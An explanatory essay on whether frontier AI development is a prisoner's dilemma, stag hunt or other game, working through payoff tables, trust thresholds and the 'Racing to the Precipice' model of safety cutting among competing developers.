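# Is frontier AI development a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt or an assurance game?

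## The games and what separates them

Frontier AI developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Each is building its next system, knows the others are too, and has reasons to finish first. If a test result or an accident suggests that the next generation of systems could do serious harm, each developer has to decide, before it knows what its rivals will do, whether to slow down.

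In game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, the model most often applied to AI is the prisoner's dilemma. Each side does best by pressing on whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had stopped. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay, disputes this use of the model. It quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wrote in 2024 that in a tight race to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) any arms control equilibrium seemed "extremely unstable". The essay replies that if the danger is large enough, the race is a stag hunt, in which each side would gladly stop if it could count on the other to stop too.

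If the race is a prisoner's dilemma, a pause needs somebody to enforce it, but if it is a stag hunt, strictly speaking, it doesn't. In a stag hunt, according to the essay, the hard part is verification and assurance. Each side has to be able to see that the other has stopped and to trust that it will stay stopped.

### Four payoffs and five games

Take the simplest case, two developers A and B that see the same warning at the same time. Each can pause, which means slowing or stopping the development of new capabilities, or race, which means carrying on at full speed. That makes four possible outcomes, and game theorists have a letter for a player's payoff in each:

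- R (the "reward") is what a developer gets if both pause.
- T (the "temptation") is what it gets if it races alone.
- P (the "punishment") is what it gets if both race.
- S (the "sucker's payoff") is what it gets if it pauses alone.

A payoff is a number for how good the developer considers an outcome, counting everything it cares about, including the size of the prize, who wins and the chance of a disaster. The analysis below depends on how the four payoffs compare.

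**Prisoner's dilemma: T > R > P > S.** A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B pauses, A gets 5 by racing and 4 by pausing. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by pausing. The same is true for B, so racing is each player's *dominant* action, the one that gives a player more whatever its rival does. Both therefore race and get 2 each, though they would get 4 each if both paused. Mutual racing is also the only *equilibrium*, a combination of actions from which neither player gains by changing its own action alone.

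*Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (Oye 1985) retells the story that gave the prisoner's dilemma its name. The police hold two suspects and can prove only a minor charge. If both keep quiet, both get a light sentence. If only one talks, the talker goes free and the other gets a very heavy sentence. If both talk, both get a moderate one. Each suspect therefore does better by talking, whatever the other does.

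**In a stag hunt, R > T, R > P and P > S.** The only change from the last table is that racing alone is now worth 3 instead of 5.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

A developer still does better by racing if its rival races (a payoff of 2 rather than 0), but it now does better by pausing if its rival pauses (4 rather than 3). Neither action is dominant, and there are two equilibria, one in which both pause and one in which both race. Both developers prefer the first, and once both have paused, neither has a reason to race, so the restraint is self-enforcing. But if both are racing, neither has a reason to stop first.

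**Chicken: T > R > S > P.** Mutual racing is now the worst outcome of all.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 4, 4 | 2, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 2 | 0, 0 |

In Oye's version of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, and the one who swerves loses face. In equilibrium, one developer races and the other gives way. A developer that could convince its rival that it will never stop would get its preferred outcome, which is a dangerous incentive when the reason to stop is a safety warning.

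In **deadlock** (T > P > R > S), racing is dominant, as in the prisoner's dilemma, but both sides prefer mutual racing to a mutual pause.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 2, 2 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 4, 4 |

Two developers who think the warning is unfounded and the delay harmful would be in this position. They would have no reason to agree to a delay, because neither wants one.

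In a **Harmony** game, R > T and S > P, so pausing is the dominant strategy. A developer that believed racing would most likely end in disaster for itself would pause whether or not others did.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 4, 4 | 3, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 3 | 0, 0 |

Deadlock and harmony get little attention from theorists because the outcome follows directly from the payoffs. Oye thinks they deserve more from anyone trying to explain real events. He cites the political scientist Harrison Wagner's advice to consider deadlock before asking why parties in conflict missed a common interest, and to consider harmony before asking how cooperating parties overcame temptation. The same advice applies to AI. Two companies that race at full speed after a warning might be in a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt without enough trust, or a deadlock, and their behavior would look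 the same from outside in each case.

### How much trust a pause needs

In a stag hunt the right choice depends on what a developer expects of its rival, and the payoffs fix exactly how confident it has to be. Say A believes that B will pause with probability p. Then A can expect pR + (1 − p)S from pausing and pT + (1 − p)P from racing. Pausing is better when

p(R − T) > (1 − p)(P − S).

On the left is what A stands to lose by racing against a rival that has paused, and on the right what it stands to lose by pausing against a rival that races, each weighted by its probability. Solving for the value of p at which the two sides are equal gives the trust threshold:

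p* = (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S))

With the stag hunt numbers above, the threshold is (2 − 0) / ((4 − 3) + (2 − 0)), or two thirds, so A should pause if it is more than two-thirds sure that B will. With the prisoner's dilemma numbers, the same formula gives 2. A probability can't exceed 1, so pausing is never the better choice for A, however much it trusts B.

If p* is above one half, a developer that has no idea what its rival will do, and so gives even odds to racing and pausing, should race. Game theorists then call racing *risk dominant*. If p* is below one half, pausing is risk dominant. In the example, racing is risk dominant even though both developers would get twice as much from a mutual pause, so the better equilibrium in a stag hunt can differ from the safer one.

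Oye held that in a game played only once, changing the sizes of the payoffs without changing their ranking cannot in theory affect the likelihood of cooperation. That is right for the prisoner's dilemma but looks wrong for the stag hunt, judging by both the formula and the evidence. Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2020), in *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games*, pooled eight laboratory experiments in which 970 people played stag hunts with various payoffs and no chance to talk beforehand. People cooperated more when 1 − p* was larger, and the link grew stronger as they gained experience. This quantity is the highest probability of the other player defecting at which cooperation is still worthwhile. Whether cooperation was risk dominant predicted behavior less well. In games where the uncooperative action was risk dominant, some groups had settled by the eighth round on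 full cooperation and others on none. So p* is a fair guide to how hard a pause will be, but it is a poor predictor of what any particular pair of players will do.

The formula also helps interpret older advice about cooperation. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), which Askell, Brundage and Hadfield wrote while all three were at OpenAI, names five conditions that make AI companies more likely to cooperate on safety. These are high trust between developers (a high p), large shared gains from cooperating (a high R), limited losses for a company whose restraint isn't reciprocated (an S that isn't too low), limited gains from exploiting others' restraint (a low T), and large shared losses if nobody cooperates (a low P). In a stag hunt, each of the last four conditions lowers p*, and trust raises p above it.

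The catch is that in a prisoner's dilemma played once, small improvements of this kind do nothing. Cutting T from 5 to 4.5 in the first table leaves racing dominant, because T is still above R. (Repeated play is another matter, since a developer that cheats today may pay for it tomorrow.)

Of the four payoffs, S probably deserves the most worry. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) observed that a man who will starve if he goes without food that day is likely to chase the rabbit, even if he prefers venison and has a high level of trust in his companions. If S in the stag hunt table drops from 0 to −20 and the other payoffs stay the same, the threshold rises from 67% to about 96%. The game is still a stag hunt, and both sides still want the pause most, but a developer that expects ruin if it stops alone will need to be nearly certain that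 its rival will stop too.

### Where the names come from

The stag hunt comes from Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality* (1755), which describes men hunting a deer. Each knew he had to stay at his post, but would go after a hare without scruple if one came within reach. Brian Skyrms, who did much to make the game known in philosophy, noted that the passage leaves several things open, including what a hare is worth and how likely the hunt is to succeed. *The Stag Hunt* (Skyrms 2001) assigns payoffs of 3 for hunting hare whatever the others do, 4 for a share of the deer, and 0 for hunting deer alone. With one partner, hunting deer then has the higher expected payoff only if a hunter is more than 75% sure that his partner will do the same. Skyrms found the same structure in two of David Hume's examples, in which two men in a boat get somewhere only if both row, and two neighbours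 can agree to drain a meadow but a thousand could not.

Scholars of international politics took up Rousseau's story but disagreed about its lesson. Kenneth Waltz used it in 1959 to illustrate why states without a common government fail to realise shared interests. Oye objected that Rousseau had meant it to illustrate how people can cooperate without such a government. The game supports both readings because it has one equilibrium in which the players cooperate and another in which they don't.

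Jervis applied the stag hunt to arms. Each state most prefers mutual disarmament, then being armed while others are disarmed, then an arms competition, and last being disarmed among armed neighbours. He was interested in how states that all want peace could still end up in an arms competition. A hunter may fear that his neighbour doesn't understand the situation, can't control himself at the sight of a rabbit, or doesn't trust another hunter. Voicing the fear gives the others a reason to expect that the speaker will defect. Jervis added that states also face the *security dilemma* of his title, in which many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe, so even purely defensive preparations can look like a reason to arm.

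The term "assurance" comes from economics. *Isolation, Assurance and the Social Rate of Discount* (Sen, 1967) compares two games to study how much a society should save and invest for the future. In the "isolation paradox", a prisoner's dilemma with many players, each person does better by defecting even if everyone else cooperates. In the "assurance problem", each person does better by cooperating if everyone else does, and by defecting otherwise. *Isolation, Assurance and Rules* (Hammond, 2008) explains both games and notes that they differ only when everyone else cooperates.

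Most authors now use "stag hunt" and "assurance game" for the same game. Some taxonomies separate them by whether T exceeds P, meaning whether a player who defects would rather the other cooperated, but which name goes with which case varies. The distinction doesn't affect the choice between pausing and racing, which depends on whether R exceeds T and whether P exceeds S, so the two names can be used interchangeably here.

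Where T exceeds P, as in the stag hunt table above, a developer that intends to race still gains if it can persuade its rival to pause. A bare promise to stop is therefore weak evidence of a developer's intentions, because one that planned to race would make the same promise.

### Would it race if its rival had stopped?

People who argue that the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt often rely on statements that are true in both games. "Everyone would be better off if we all slowed down" means that R is greater than P, and "We can't stop while they carry on" means that P is greater than S. Each inequality holds in both games, so a chief executive could sincerely make both statements without revealing which game the company is in.

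The two games differ in whether R or T is larger. If a developer could verify that its rival had stopped, it would still race in a prisoner's dilemma, because it would gain more by racing alone than by stopping too, but it would stop in a stag hunt. Jervis made much the same distinction when he wrote that the prisoner's dilemma contains offensive as well as defensive incentives to defect. In a stag hunt, a developer races only because it fears its rival will, and evidence about the rival can remove that fear, whereas the same evidence makes racing no less attractive in a prisoner's dilemma.

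The developer must be able to verify the stop, because a company that keeps going out of doubt about its rival's word could prefer either T or R. Even then, the test doesn't distinguish all five games. A developer in chicken or deadlock would also race past a stopped rival, and one in harmony would not. Identifying those games also requires asking whether the developer would stop while its rival raced, and whether it wants a mutual pause.

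Descriptions of AI risks seldom specify which game the parties are playing. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to match some 1,600 entries in a public repository of AI risks with every standard two-player game that could plausibly describe them. The model classified 604 entries as involving real strategic interaction and matched these with about three games each on average. The researchers then turned each pairing of a risk and a game into a scenario that stated how each side ranked the four outcomes. Two people read 30 of these scenarios without seeing any numbers and agreed on the game in 26 of them. So the games are fairly easy to tell apart once each side's preferences are stated. The paper gives capability races as its example of a prisoner's dilemma and the adoption of safe practices as its example of a stag hunt. A pause after a warning has features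 of both.

The same comparison is missing from a British army memorandum of 1903, reproduced by Jervis, on whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might build one too. If Britain alone built, it would gain a considerable defensive advantage at considerable cost. If Russia alone built, Britain would be much worse off. If both built, the advantages would cancel out, and Britain would have spent a good deal of money for no gain. The memorandum favoured building the railway. Its reasoning implies that P was greater than S and that R was greater than P. It doesn't show whether Britain would still have wanted the railway if Russia had agreed not to build one, because the author never considered the case in which neither side built.

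## How the prize, the rivalry and the accident risk decide the game

Whether a developer would race past a rival that had stopped depends on how much it wants to win and how dangerous it thinks racing is. A small, illustrative model makes this trade-off exact, but nobody has measured the quantities in it. Its payoff scale comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which models teams competing to build the first powerful AI.

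### A model with two unknowns

Suppose a developer values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e is its *enmity*. If e is 0, it doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A company that expects to go bankrupt if it comes second has a high e even if it doesn't hate its rival. The *accident risk* d is the probability that a racing developer's success ends in disaster.

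Assume also that two developers making the same choice are equally likely to finish first, that a developer racing alone always wins, and that pausing removes the risk. A pause here is a delay, so if both pause, one of them still succeeds later, but safely. The four payoffs follow:

- R = 1 − e/2. Both pause, and each developer has an even chance of getting 1 or 1 − e.
- T = 1 − d. The lone racer wins, and gets 1 unless there is a disaster.
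- P = (1 − d)(1 − e/2). Both race, with the same even chance as in R, but only if there is no disaster.
- S = (1 − d)(1 − e). The rival wins, safely or not.

R is greater than P whenever there is any accident risk, and P is greater than S whenever there is any enmity (unless disaster is certain). That leaves the comparison of T with R, and the difference between them is simple:

T − R = e/2 − d

If its rival has stopped, a developer can raise its chance of winning from one half to one by racing. This increases its expected payoff by e/2, but the added accident risk lowers it by d. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma when d is less than e/2 and a stag hunt when d is greater than e/2.

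Putting the payoffs into the formula for the trust threshold gives

p* = (1 − d)(e/2) / (d(1 − e/2)).

The threshold falls as racing gets more dangerous. It drops below one half, which makes restraint risk dominant, once d exceeds 2e/(2 + e). With e at 0.5, the results are:

| Accident risk d | R | T | P | S | Game | p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.675 | 0.45 | Prisoner's dilemma | none |
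| 30% | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.525 | 0.35 | Stag hunt | 0.78 |
| 40% | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.30 | Stag hunt | 0.50 |

Although the game changes at 25%, a developer would probably race at 26%, just as it would at 24%. At 26%, pausing would make sense only if the developer were about 95% sure its rival would pause too. The practical difference is that an agreement would need an enforcer at 24% but only very good verification at 26%.

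### When a second racer adds danger

P stays above S in this model even if the accident risk is 90%. A developer whose rival is racing can't avert the disaster by stopping, so it might as well try to win. In an account published by the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy, Dziuda gives the same reason why firms might keep racing when the expected value of success has turned negative.

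The reasoning is weaker if a second racer makes disaster more likely. Let d1 be the risk when one developer races and d2 the higher risk when two do. Then T and S depend on d1, and P depends on d2. Pausing against a racing rival becomes the better choice (S > P) when

d2 > 1 − (1 − d1)(1 − e)/(1 − e/2).

That makes four games possible:

| | d2 below the cut-off | d2 above the cut-off |
|---|---|---|
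| **d1 below e/2** | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken |
| **d1 above e/2** | Stag hunt | Harmony |

With e at 0.5, the game is chicken if the risk of disaster is 10% when one developer races and 50% when both do. Racing alone is worth 0.90, a mutual pause 0.75, pausing alone 0.45 and mutual racing 0.375. If the risks rise to 30% and 60%, the game becomes harmony, because a developer does better by pausing whether its rival pauses (0.75 against 0.70) or races (0.35 against 0.30). Neither game can arise when e is 1, because a developer that regards losing as no better than disaster gains nothing by pausing while its rival races.

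One natural assumption is that each racer's system has an independent chance d1 of causing disaster, so two racers avoid disaster only if both systems turn out safe. Then d2 is 1 − (1 − d1)². The game is a prisoner's dilemma when d1 is below e/2, a stag hunt when d1 is between e/2 and e/(2 − e), and harmony when d1 is higher. For e = 0.5, the stag hunt covers values of d1 from 25% to 33%. For e = 0.2, it covers only 10% to 11%.

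On this assumption, developers who only mildly dislike losing would mostly be in either a prisoner's dilemma or a game where they should stop even if their rival continues. But the assumption requires that the loser's system gets built and can still do harm after the winner's exists. If the first superintelligence can prevent all later ones, a second developer adds danger only by making both rush.

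Separate gambles never produce a game of chicken. That game arises only if competition makes each system much more dangerous than it would have been alone. This could happen if a lone racer used its lead to test carefully, while a developer with a rival close behind felt it couldn't.

### What a pause has to achieve

The most important assumption is that pausing removes the risk. A real pause might leave some of the risk in place, and might also do harm, such as by delaying cures for disease. Reducing the value of a mutual pause by a fraction x accounts for both, so that R becomes (1 − x)(1 − e/2).

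The stag hunt in the table above, with e at 0.5 and d at 30%, remains a stag hunt only while x is below about 7%. Between 7% and 30% it is a prisoner's dilemma, and above 30% it is deadlock, because pausing then does more harm than the accidents it prevents. A pause that cut the accident risk from 30% to 10% would prevent two disasters in three, yet each developer would still do better by racing while its rival paused (0.70) than by pausing too (0.675). So a warning that comes with a known fix is much better for cooperation than one that nobody knows how to act on, even if the danger is the same.

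A model can also start from a deadlock. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which the payoffs for each round form a deadlock, and only the accumulating risk of an accident turns the whole race into a social dilemma.

By contrast, the assumption that a lone racer always wins may make cooperation look harder than it is. Suppose the rival notices and starts racing again, so that the first to break the pause wins only three times in four. With e at 0.5, the accident risk needed for a stag hunt then falls from 25% to about 14%.

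*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a proposal for chips that could verify or enforce AI agreements, includes a similar calculation for two states. It assumes that winning is worth 1.5 times as much as the existing balance of power and that an uncontrolled race has a 10% chance of catastrophe. An agreement is then stable as long as the first side to defect has less than a 74% chance of winning. The calculation also treats defeat by a rival as no better than catastrophe, which the paper concedes is unrealistic and makes defection look less tempting than it is. The paper also concedes that a side sure of winning could give up some of its lead to reduce the danger, which would make defection attractive again.

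*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) contains the published model most similar to the illustrative one. It also has two states. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, so W corresponds to e. A catastrophe is worth −C, where C can be arbitrarily large. A state that wins by racing causes a catastrophe 15% of the time, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. Racing improves a state's chance of winning but doesn't guarantee it.

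For two equally capable states with W at 1 and little uncertainty about the technology, their formulas give a lone racer an 82% chance of winning. Racing is then dominant if C is below about 1.6, the game is a stag hunt if C is between 1.6 and 8.9, and it is harmony above that. (They call the stag hunt region "Trust", and Katzke and Futerman (2024) had already described the race between states as a trust dilemma.) Harmony is possible here even though a second racer doesn't add a separate risk of catastrophe. A state that pauses alone still has an 18% chance of winning, and it would win safely, so pausing slightly lowers the overall risk. If a catastrophe is bad enough, that reduction is worth more than a better chance of winning.

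Doubling the uncertainty about the technology makes speed less decisive, and the two boundaries drop to about 0.8 and 2.2. So a developer's beliefs about how much a sprint would help can matter as much as its beliefs about the danger.

### Five factors, two causes

Of the five factors that Askell and colleagues identified as helping companies cooperate, all but trust concern payoffs. (By cooperation they mean keeping up an acceptable level of investment in responsible development, which is less than a pause.) In the model with a single accident risk, those four all depend on d and e, and a change in either moves several of them at once:

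| Factor | Quantity | If accident risk d rises | If enmity e rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| High trust | p is high | no direct effect | no direct effect |
| Shared upside | R is high | no change | worse |
| Low exposure | S is high | worse | worse |
| Low advantage | T is low | better | no change |
| Shared downside | P is low | better | better |

A more alarming warning makes racing less attractive but also hurts a developer that pauses alone, because the rival it leaves in front is now more likely to cause a disaster. The first effect is larger in this model, so p* falls as d rises. Greater enmity raises p*, although it also makes mutual racing worse. Askell and colleagues mention that enmity increases exposure. In the model, it also reduces the shared benefit of pausing, since either side might still win after the pause and the other would be worse off for it.

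They treat trust as partly dependent on the payoffs. If A's incentives to cooperate improve and B can see this, B has more reason to expect cooperation, which gives A more reason to expect it from B. Distrust can build up in the same way. They make an exception for anti-coordination games such as chicken, where greater confidence that a rival will give way is a reason to press on. A company's public promise to stop after a warning would reassure its rival in a stag hunt, but in chicken it would encourage the rival to continue.

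They also discuss how outside institutions change the payoffs. If a company has to pay for the harm its product does, it gains less by cutting corners to get ahead, which lowers both T and P. Customers who pay more for safe products raise R and S. They also note that any change to payoffs or trust that would solve a prisoner's dilemma would solve a stag hunt, but not every change that solves a stag hunt would solve a prisoner's dilemma. Someone unsure which game developers are in therefore has reason to prefer measures that lower T, such as liability, to measures that only build trust.

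### The argument that the race is a stag hunt

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* starts with nuclear weapons and describes two games. The first is about building them. Suppose that building them costs 1 and that whoever has them first can take 2 from the other side. Then R is 0, T is 1, P is −1 and S is −2, which is a prisoner's dilemma. The second game is about using them, when each side can retaliate after being hit, but less effectively than if it had struck first. Here the essay sets R at 0, T at −2, P at −4 and S at −5. This is a stag hunt in which cooperation is easy, since each side needs to be only a third sure that the other won't strike.

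The author is responding to a post by Hunter Ash, a critic of AI safety arguments. Ash argued that building a superintelligence, unlike building nuclear weapons, amounts to using it, so the loser cannot retaliate. He concluded that deterrence fails unless the probability of doom is "well north of 50%".

The author replies with a model in which each side's payoff, R, is 0 if neither builds. The winner gains W and the loser loses the same amount, but if the winner loses control of its AI, both sides get a large negative payoff D. If both build, each has an even chance of winning. Once the probability of losing control exceeds W/(W + |D|), a lone builder has a negative expected payoff, and the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt.

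This is the same arithmetic as in the illustrative model, measured from a different zero. There, winning is better than a mutual pause by e/2, and disaster is worse than a mutual pause by 1 − e/2, so the essay's cut-off is e/2 again. The examples in the essay therefore translate into levels of enmity:

| Size of D compared with W | Equivalent e | Stag hunt above | Restraint risk dominant above |
|---|---|---|---|
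| Equal | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 9 times | 0.2 | 10% | 18% |
| 99 times | 0.02 | 1% | 2% |

Ash's 50% threshold is right if one thinks doom is as bad as winning is good. The essay's author considers nine times as bad a fairly conservative ratio, since doom means losing control of the future and probably extinction, and thinks 99 times is plausible. Those ratios lower the threshold to 10% and 1% respectively. The essay cites Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk, who have given probabilities of doom of 10% or more, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who has called the risk "definitely non-zero". The author infers that, given these leaders' own views, cooperation with China should be possible in game-theoretic terms.

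That inference depends on how bad the leaders think doom would be relative to how good winning would be, as well as on how likely they think doom is. The essay has no evidence about the relative stakes. It also treats an agreement as feasible whenever it is an equilibrium. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, an 11% risk makes mutual restraint an equilibrium, but each side would have to be about 90% sure that the other would hold back before doing so itself.

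A footnote in the essay points out that the cut-off doesn't depend on how bad losing is, so Ash's fear of losing "never takes us from a Stag Hunt to a Prisoner's Dilemma". This is correct if a pause means nobody ever builds. If a pause only postpones the race, as in the illustrative model, each side still faces the chance of losing later, so a greater fear of losing lowers R and raises the cut-off. Even with a permanent pause, a greater fear of losing raises the trust threshold. With a 15% risk of doom and the ratio of nine, the threshold is 63% if losing is as bad as winning is good, and 77% if losing is three times as bad.

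The essay credits Katja Grace with making the point earlier, but she has put it more cautiously. In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), she wrote that going fast is "not clearly good, even selfishly", which allows that it sometimes could be.

One commenter on the 2026 essay suggested that winning might be at least as good as doom is bad, since the winner could devote the resources of a large part of the universe to its own values. If winning were three times as good as doom is bad, the cut-off would rise to 75%. The commenter doubted that people in power reason this way, but thought they might be moved by the chance to live more or less indefinitely, instead of dying of old age, if superintelligence comes soon. The author replied that most government decision-makers don't take this into account, though company heads might. If they do, it counts against delay, and if it counts heavily enough,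 the result is deadlock.

The reader also said that a victorious rival would be unlikely to destroy the loser and would probably share most of its values. The author agreed that this matters if it makes losing less bad than winning is good, because both sides would then prefer to race when the risk is very low. For instance, if losing is half as bad as winning is good, and doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the game is deadlock below a risk of about 3%.

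Another reader proposed a "Doomsday" game in which everyone gets the same terrible payoff if anyone builds. The author classed this as harmony and said it arises in the essay's model only when doom is certain, because in that model the first superintelligence determines the outcome. But the author conceded that if a misaligned AI built by a loser of the race could also cause doom, harmony would cover the whole upper range of risks, and the size of that range would depend on how likely the loser's AI was to cause doom.

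## The "Racing to the Precipice" model

A developer that keeps going after a warning can still choose how careful to be. That is the only choice developers make in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, from which the illustrative model borrowed its payoff scale. They released their model as a technical report in 2013 and published it in the journal *AI & Society* in 2016. Much of the later theory of AI races extends or criticizes it.

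### The set-up

The model has n teams. Each has a capability c, which is how fast it could build a powerful AI if it took no precautions. Capability is a random number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. Each team chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its final score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI.

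Only the winner's safety level then matters. The winning AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. As before, a team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster.

The parameter µ measures how large differences in capability can be relative to the effect of precautions on a team's score. Going from no precautions to complete safety always lowers that score by one point. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) interpret µ in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* as the difficulty of building the AI relative to the difficulty of making it fully safe. If µ is 10, a team gains little by skimping on safety. If µ is close to 0, skimping almost entirely determines which team wins, and the only equilibrium is for every team to take no precautions.

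### When nobody knows who is ahead

Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research was close to this when they wrote, because organisations knew their own resources but not how hard the problem was or which approach would solve it.

Since the teams are all in the same position, assume that they all choose the same s, which gives each a 1/n chance of winning. Now let one team reduce its safety by a small amount ε. This has two effects:

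- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is better than seeing a rival win by e, provided the AI works, which has probability s. The team therefore gains ε × se/µ.
- It had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has now added ε to the probability of disaster. It therefore loses ε/n.

In equilibrium the two effects cancel out, so se/µ = 1/n, and

s = µ/(en).

Suppose there are two teams, with µ = 1 and e = 1. If both start at full safety, cutting it a little gains a team twice as much as it loses, so both cut. As they do, winning becomes less valuable, because the winner's AI is less likely to work. At s = 0.5, neither team gains by cutting further, and the risk of disaster is 50%. Both teams would be better off if both kept full safety, but neither can bring that about alone. Their chances of winning would be the same, and each team's expected payoff would be 0.5 instead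 of 0.25.

If µ is at least en, the formula gives a value of 1 or more. Since s can't exceed 1, every team chooses full safety, and no team gains by cutting safety even slightly. The model therefore predicts stable caution when µ is at least en and a race to the bottom when it is lower. For two teams with µ at 1, caution is stable as long as e is no more than 0.5. Above that, the risk of disaster rises gradually, reaching only 17% at an e of 0.6.

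Outsiders could also change some of the conditions that set this boundary. Bova and colleagues add a "windfall clause", under which the winner gives away a share of its profits, and show that it affects safety in the same way as lower enmity. If two teams with µ and e both at 1 pledged half the prize to causes that each valued as highly as its own success, their effective enmity would fall to 0.5. Without information about capabilities, the risk of disaster would then drop from 50% to zero.

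### When teams know their capabilities

In the second case, each team knows its own capability but not its rivals'. Call this capability x. The probability that all the other teams are weaker is (x/µ) to the power n − 1, and balancing the same two effects as before gives

s(x) = x / (1 + e(n − 1)), up to a maximum of 1.

Strong teams are more careful than weak ones because they would probably win anyway, so they have more to lose from a disaster. The most capable team still wins, but its safety now depends on how capable it is.

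In the third case, everyone knows everyone's capability, and the outcome depends on the gap Δ between the top two teams. The second team can overtake the leader only by choosing a safety level at least Δ below the leader's. If the leader's safety is s, overtaking is worth just under s − Δ to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The second team therefore has no reason to try if s is no more than Δ/e, so the leader chooses that level, again up to a maximum of 1. A leader whose lead is at least e chooses full safety. With a lead half that size, it accepts a 50% risk of disaster. If the top two teams are level, neither takes any precautions and disaster is certain.

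Averaging over all the capabilities that teams might have gives the overall risk. In the table, K stands for 1 + e(n − 1).

| What teams know | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 − µ/(en) if µ < en, otherwise 0 |
| Their own capability | 1 − nµ/((n + 1)K) if µ < K, otherwise Kⁿ/((n + 1)µⁿ) |
| Everyone's capability | 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) if µ < e, otherwise the same plus (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)µⁿ) |

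For two teams, these formulas give:

| | Nothing | Own capability | Everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| µ = 1, e = 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| µ = 1, e = 0.5 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| µ = 4, e = 1 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.23 |

### Why knowing more can be dangerous

The race is safest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. If each team knows only its own capability, even the strongest possible team is no more careful than every team would be without that knowledge. With two teams and µ and e both at 1, the strongest possible team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and any weaker team chooses less.

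This happens because weaker teams make up part of their disadvantage by taking risks, which brings the scores closer together. In this example, scores span a range of 1 without information but only 0.5 with private information. A small cut in safety is then twice as likely to change who wins, so strong teams cut safety too.

Public information creates a different danger, because a leader that knows a rival is just behind has less room for precautions than one that knows it is far ahead. Which kind of information is worse depends on how often each danger arises. Under private information, the winner is reckless only if it is weak, which requires every team to be weak. Under public information, the danger arises whenever the top two teams are close. As µ grows, the chance that all the teams are weak falls roughly in proportion to 1/µⁿ, much faster than the chance that the top two are close,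 which falls roughly in proportion to 1/µ. That is why public information is nearly three times as dangerous as private information when µ is 4.

The claim in the abstract that danger increases the more teams know about each other's capabilities and their own is too broad. With µ at 1 and e at 0.5, telling teams about their rivals' capabilities as well as their own lowers the risk from 56% to 42%. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge in the body of the paper that public information can be safer when µ and e are low. Throughout the model, however, ignorance is at least as safe as either kind of knowledge.

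More teams also make the race more dangerous, except in some cases with private information. In the first row of the last table, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 50% to 80% if teams know nothing. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a newer model in which splitting an industry into more firms also shifts its resources toward speed.

### Adding luck

In this model the highest score always wins. That gives level rivals a very strong reason to cut corners, because the smallest cut turns an even chance into certain victory. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replaced this rule with one that leaves room for luck. If one of two states is ahead by a score of g, its chance of winning is

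1 / (1 + exp(−mg)).

The parameter m is the *decisiveness* of the race. If m is 0, the winner is random, and as m grows without limit, the model approaches the original one. With a lead of 0.1, a state wins 60% of the time if m is 4 and 73% of the time if m is 10.

This makes a large difference when rivals are evenly matched and know it. Under the new rule, cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a state's chance of winning by only mε/4. Balancing gain against loss as before gives an equilibrium safety level of 2/(me), up to a maximum of 1. If e is 0.5, two evenly matched states choose full safety as long as m is no more than 4, whereas in the original model they would take no precautions.

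The information result also changes with decisiveness, m. In an example that Emery-Xu and colleagues calculated, with µ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, private information is the most dangerous condition when m is below about 6, and public information is the most dangerous above that. In a less decisive race, public information lowers risk more by showing states that they are far apart than it raises risk by showing them that they are close. Ignorance remains at least as safe as private information at every level of decisiveness.

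In this example, the warning about highly decisive races does not extend to perfectly decisive ones. With the same µ and enmity, the original formulas, which describe a perfectly decisive race, give a risk of about 49% under both private and public information. Openness therefore seems to be the worse option here only when skill matters a lot but luck still has some effect.

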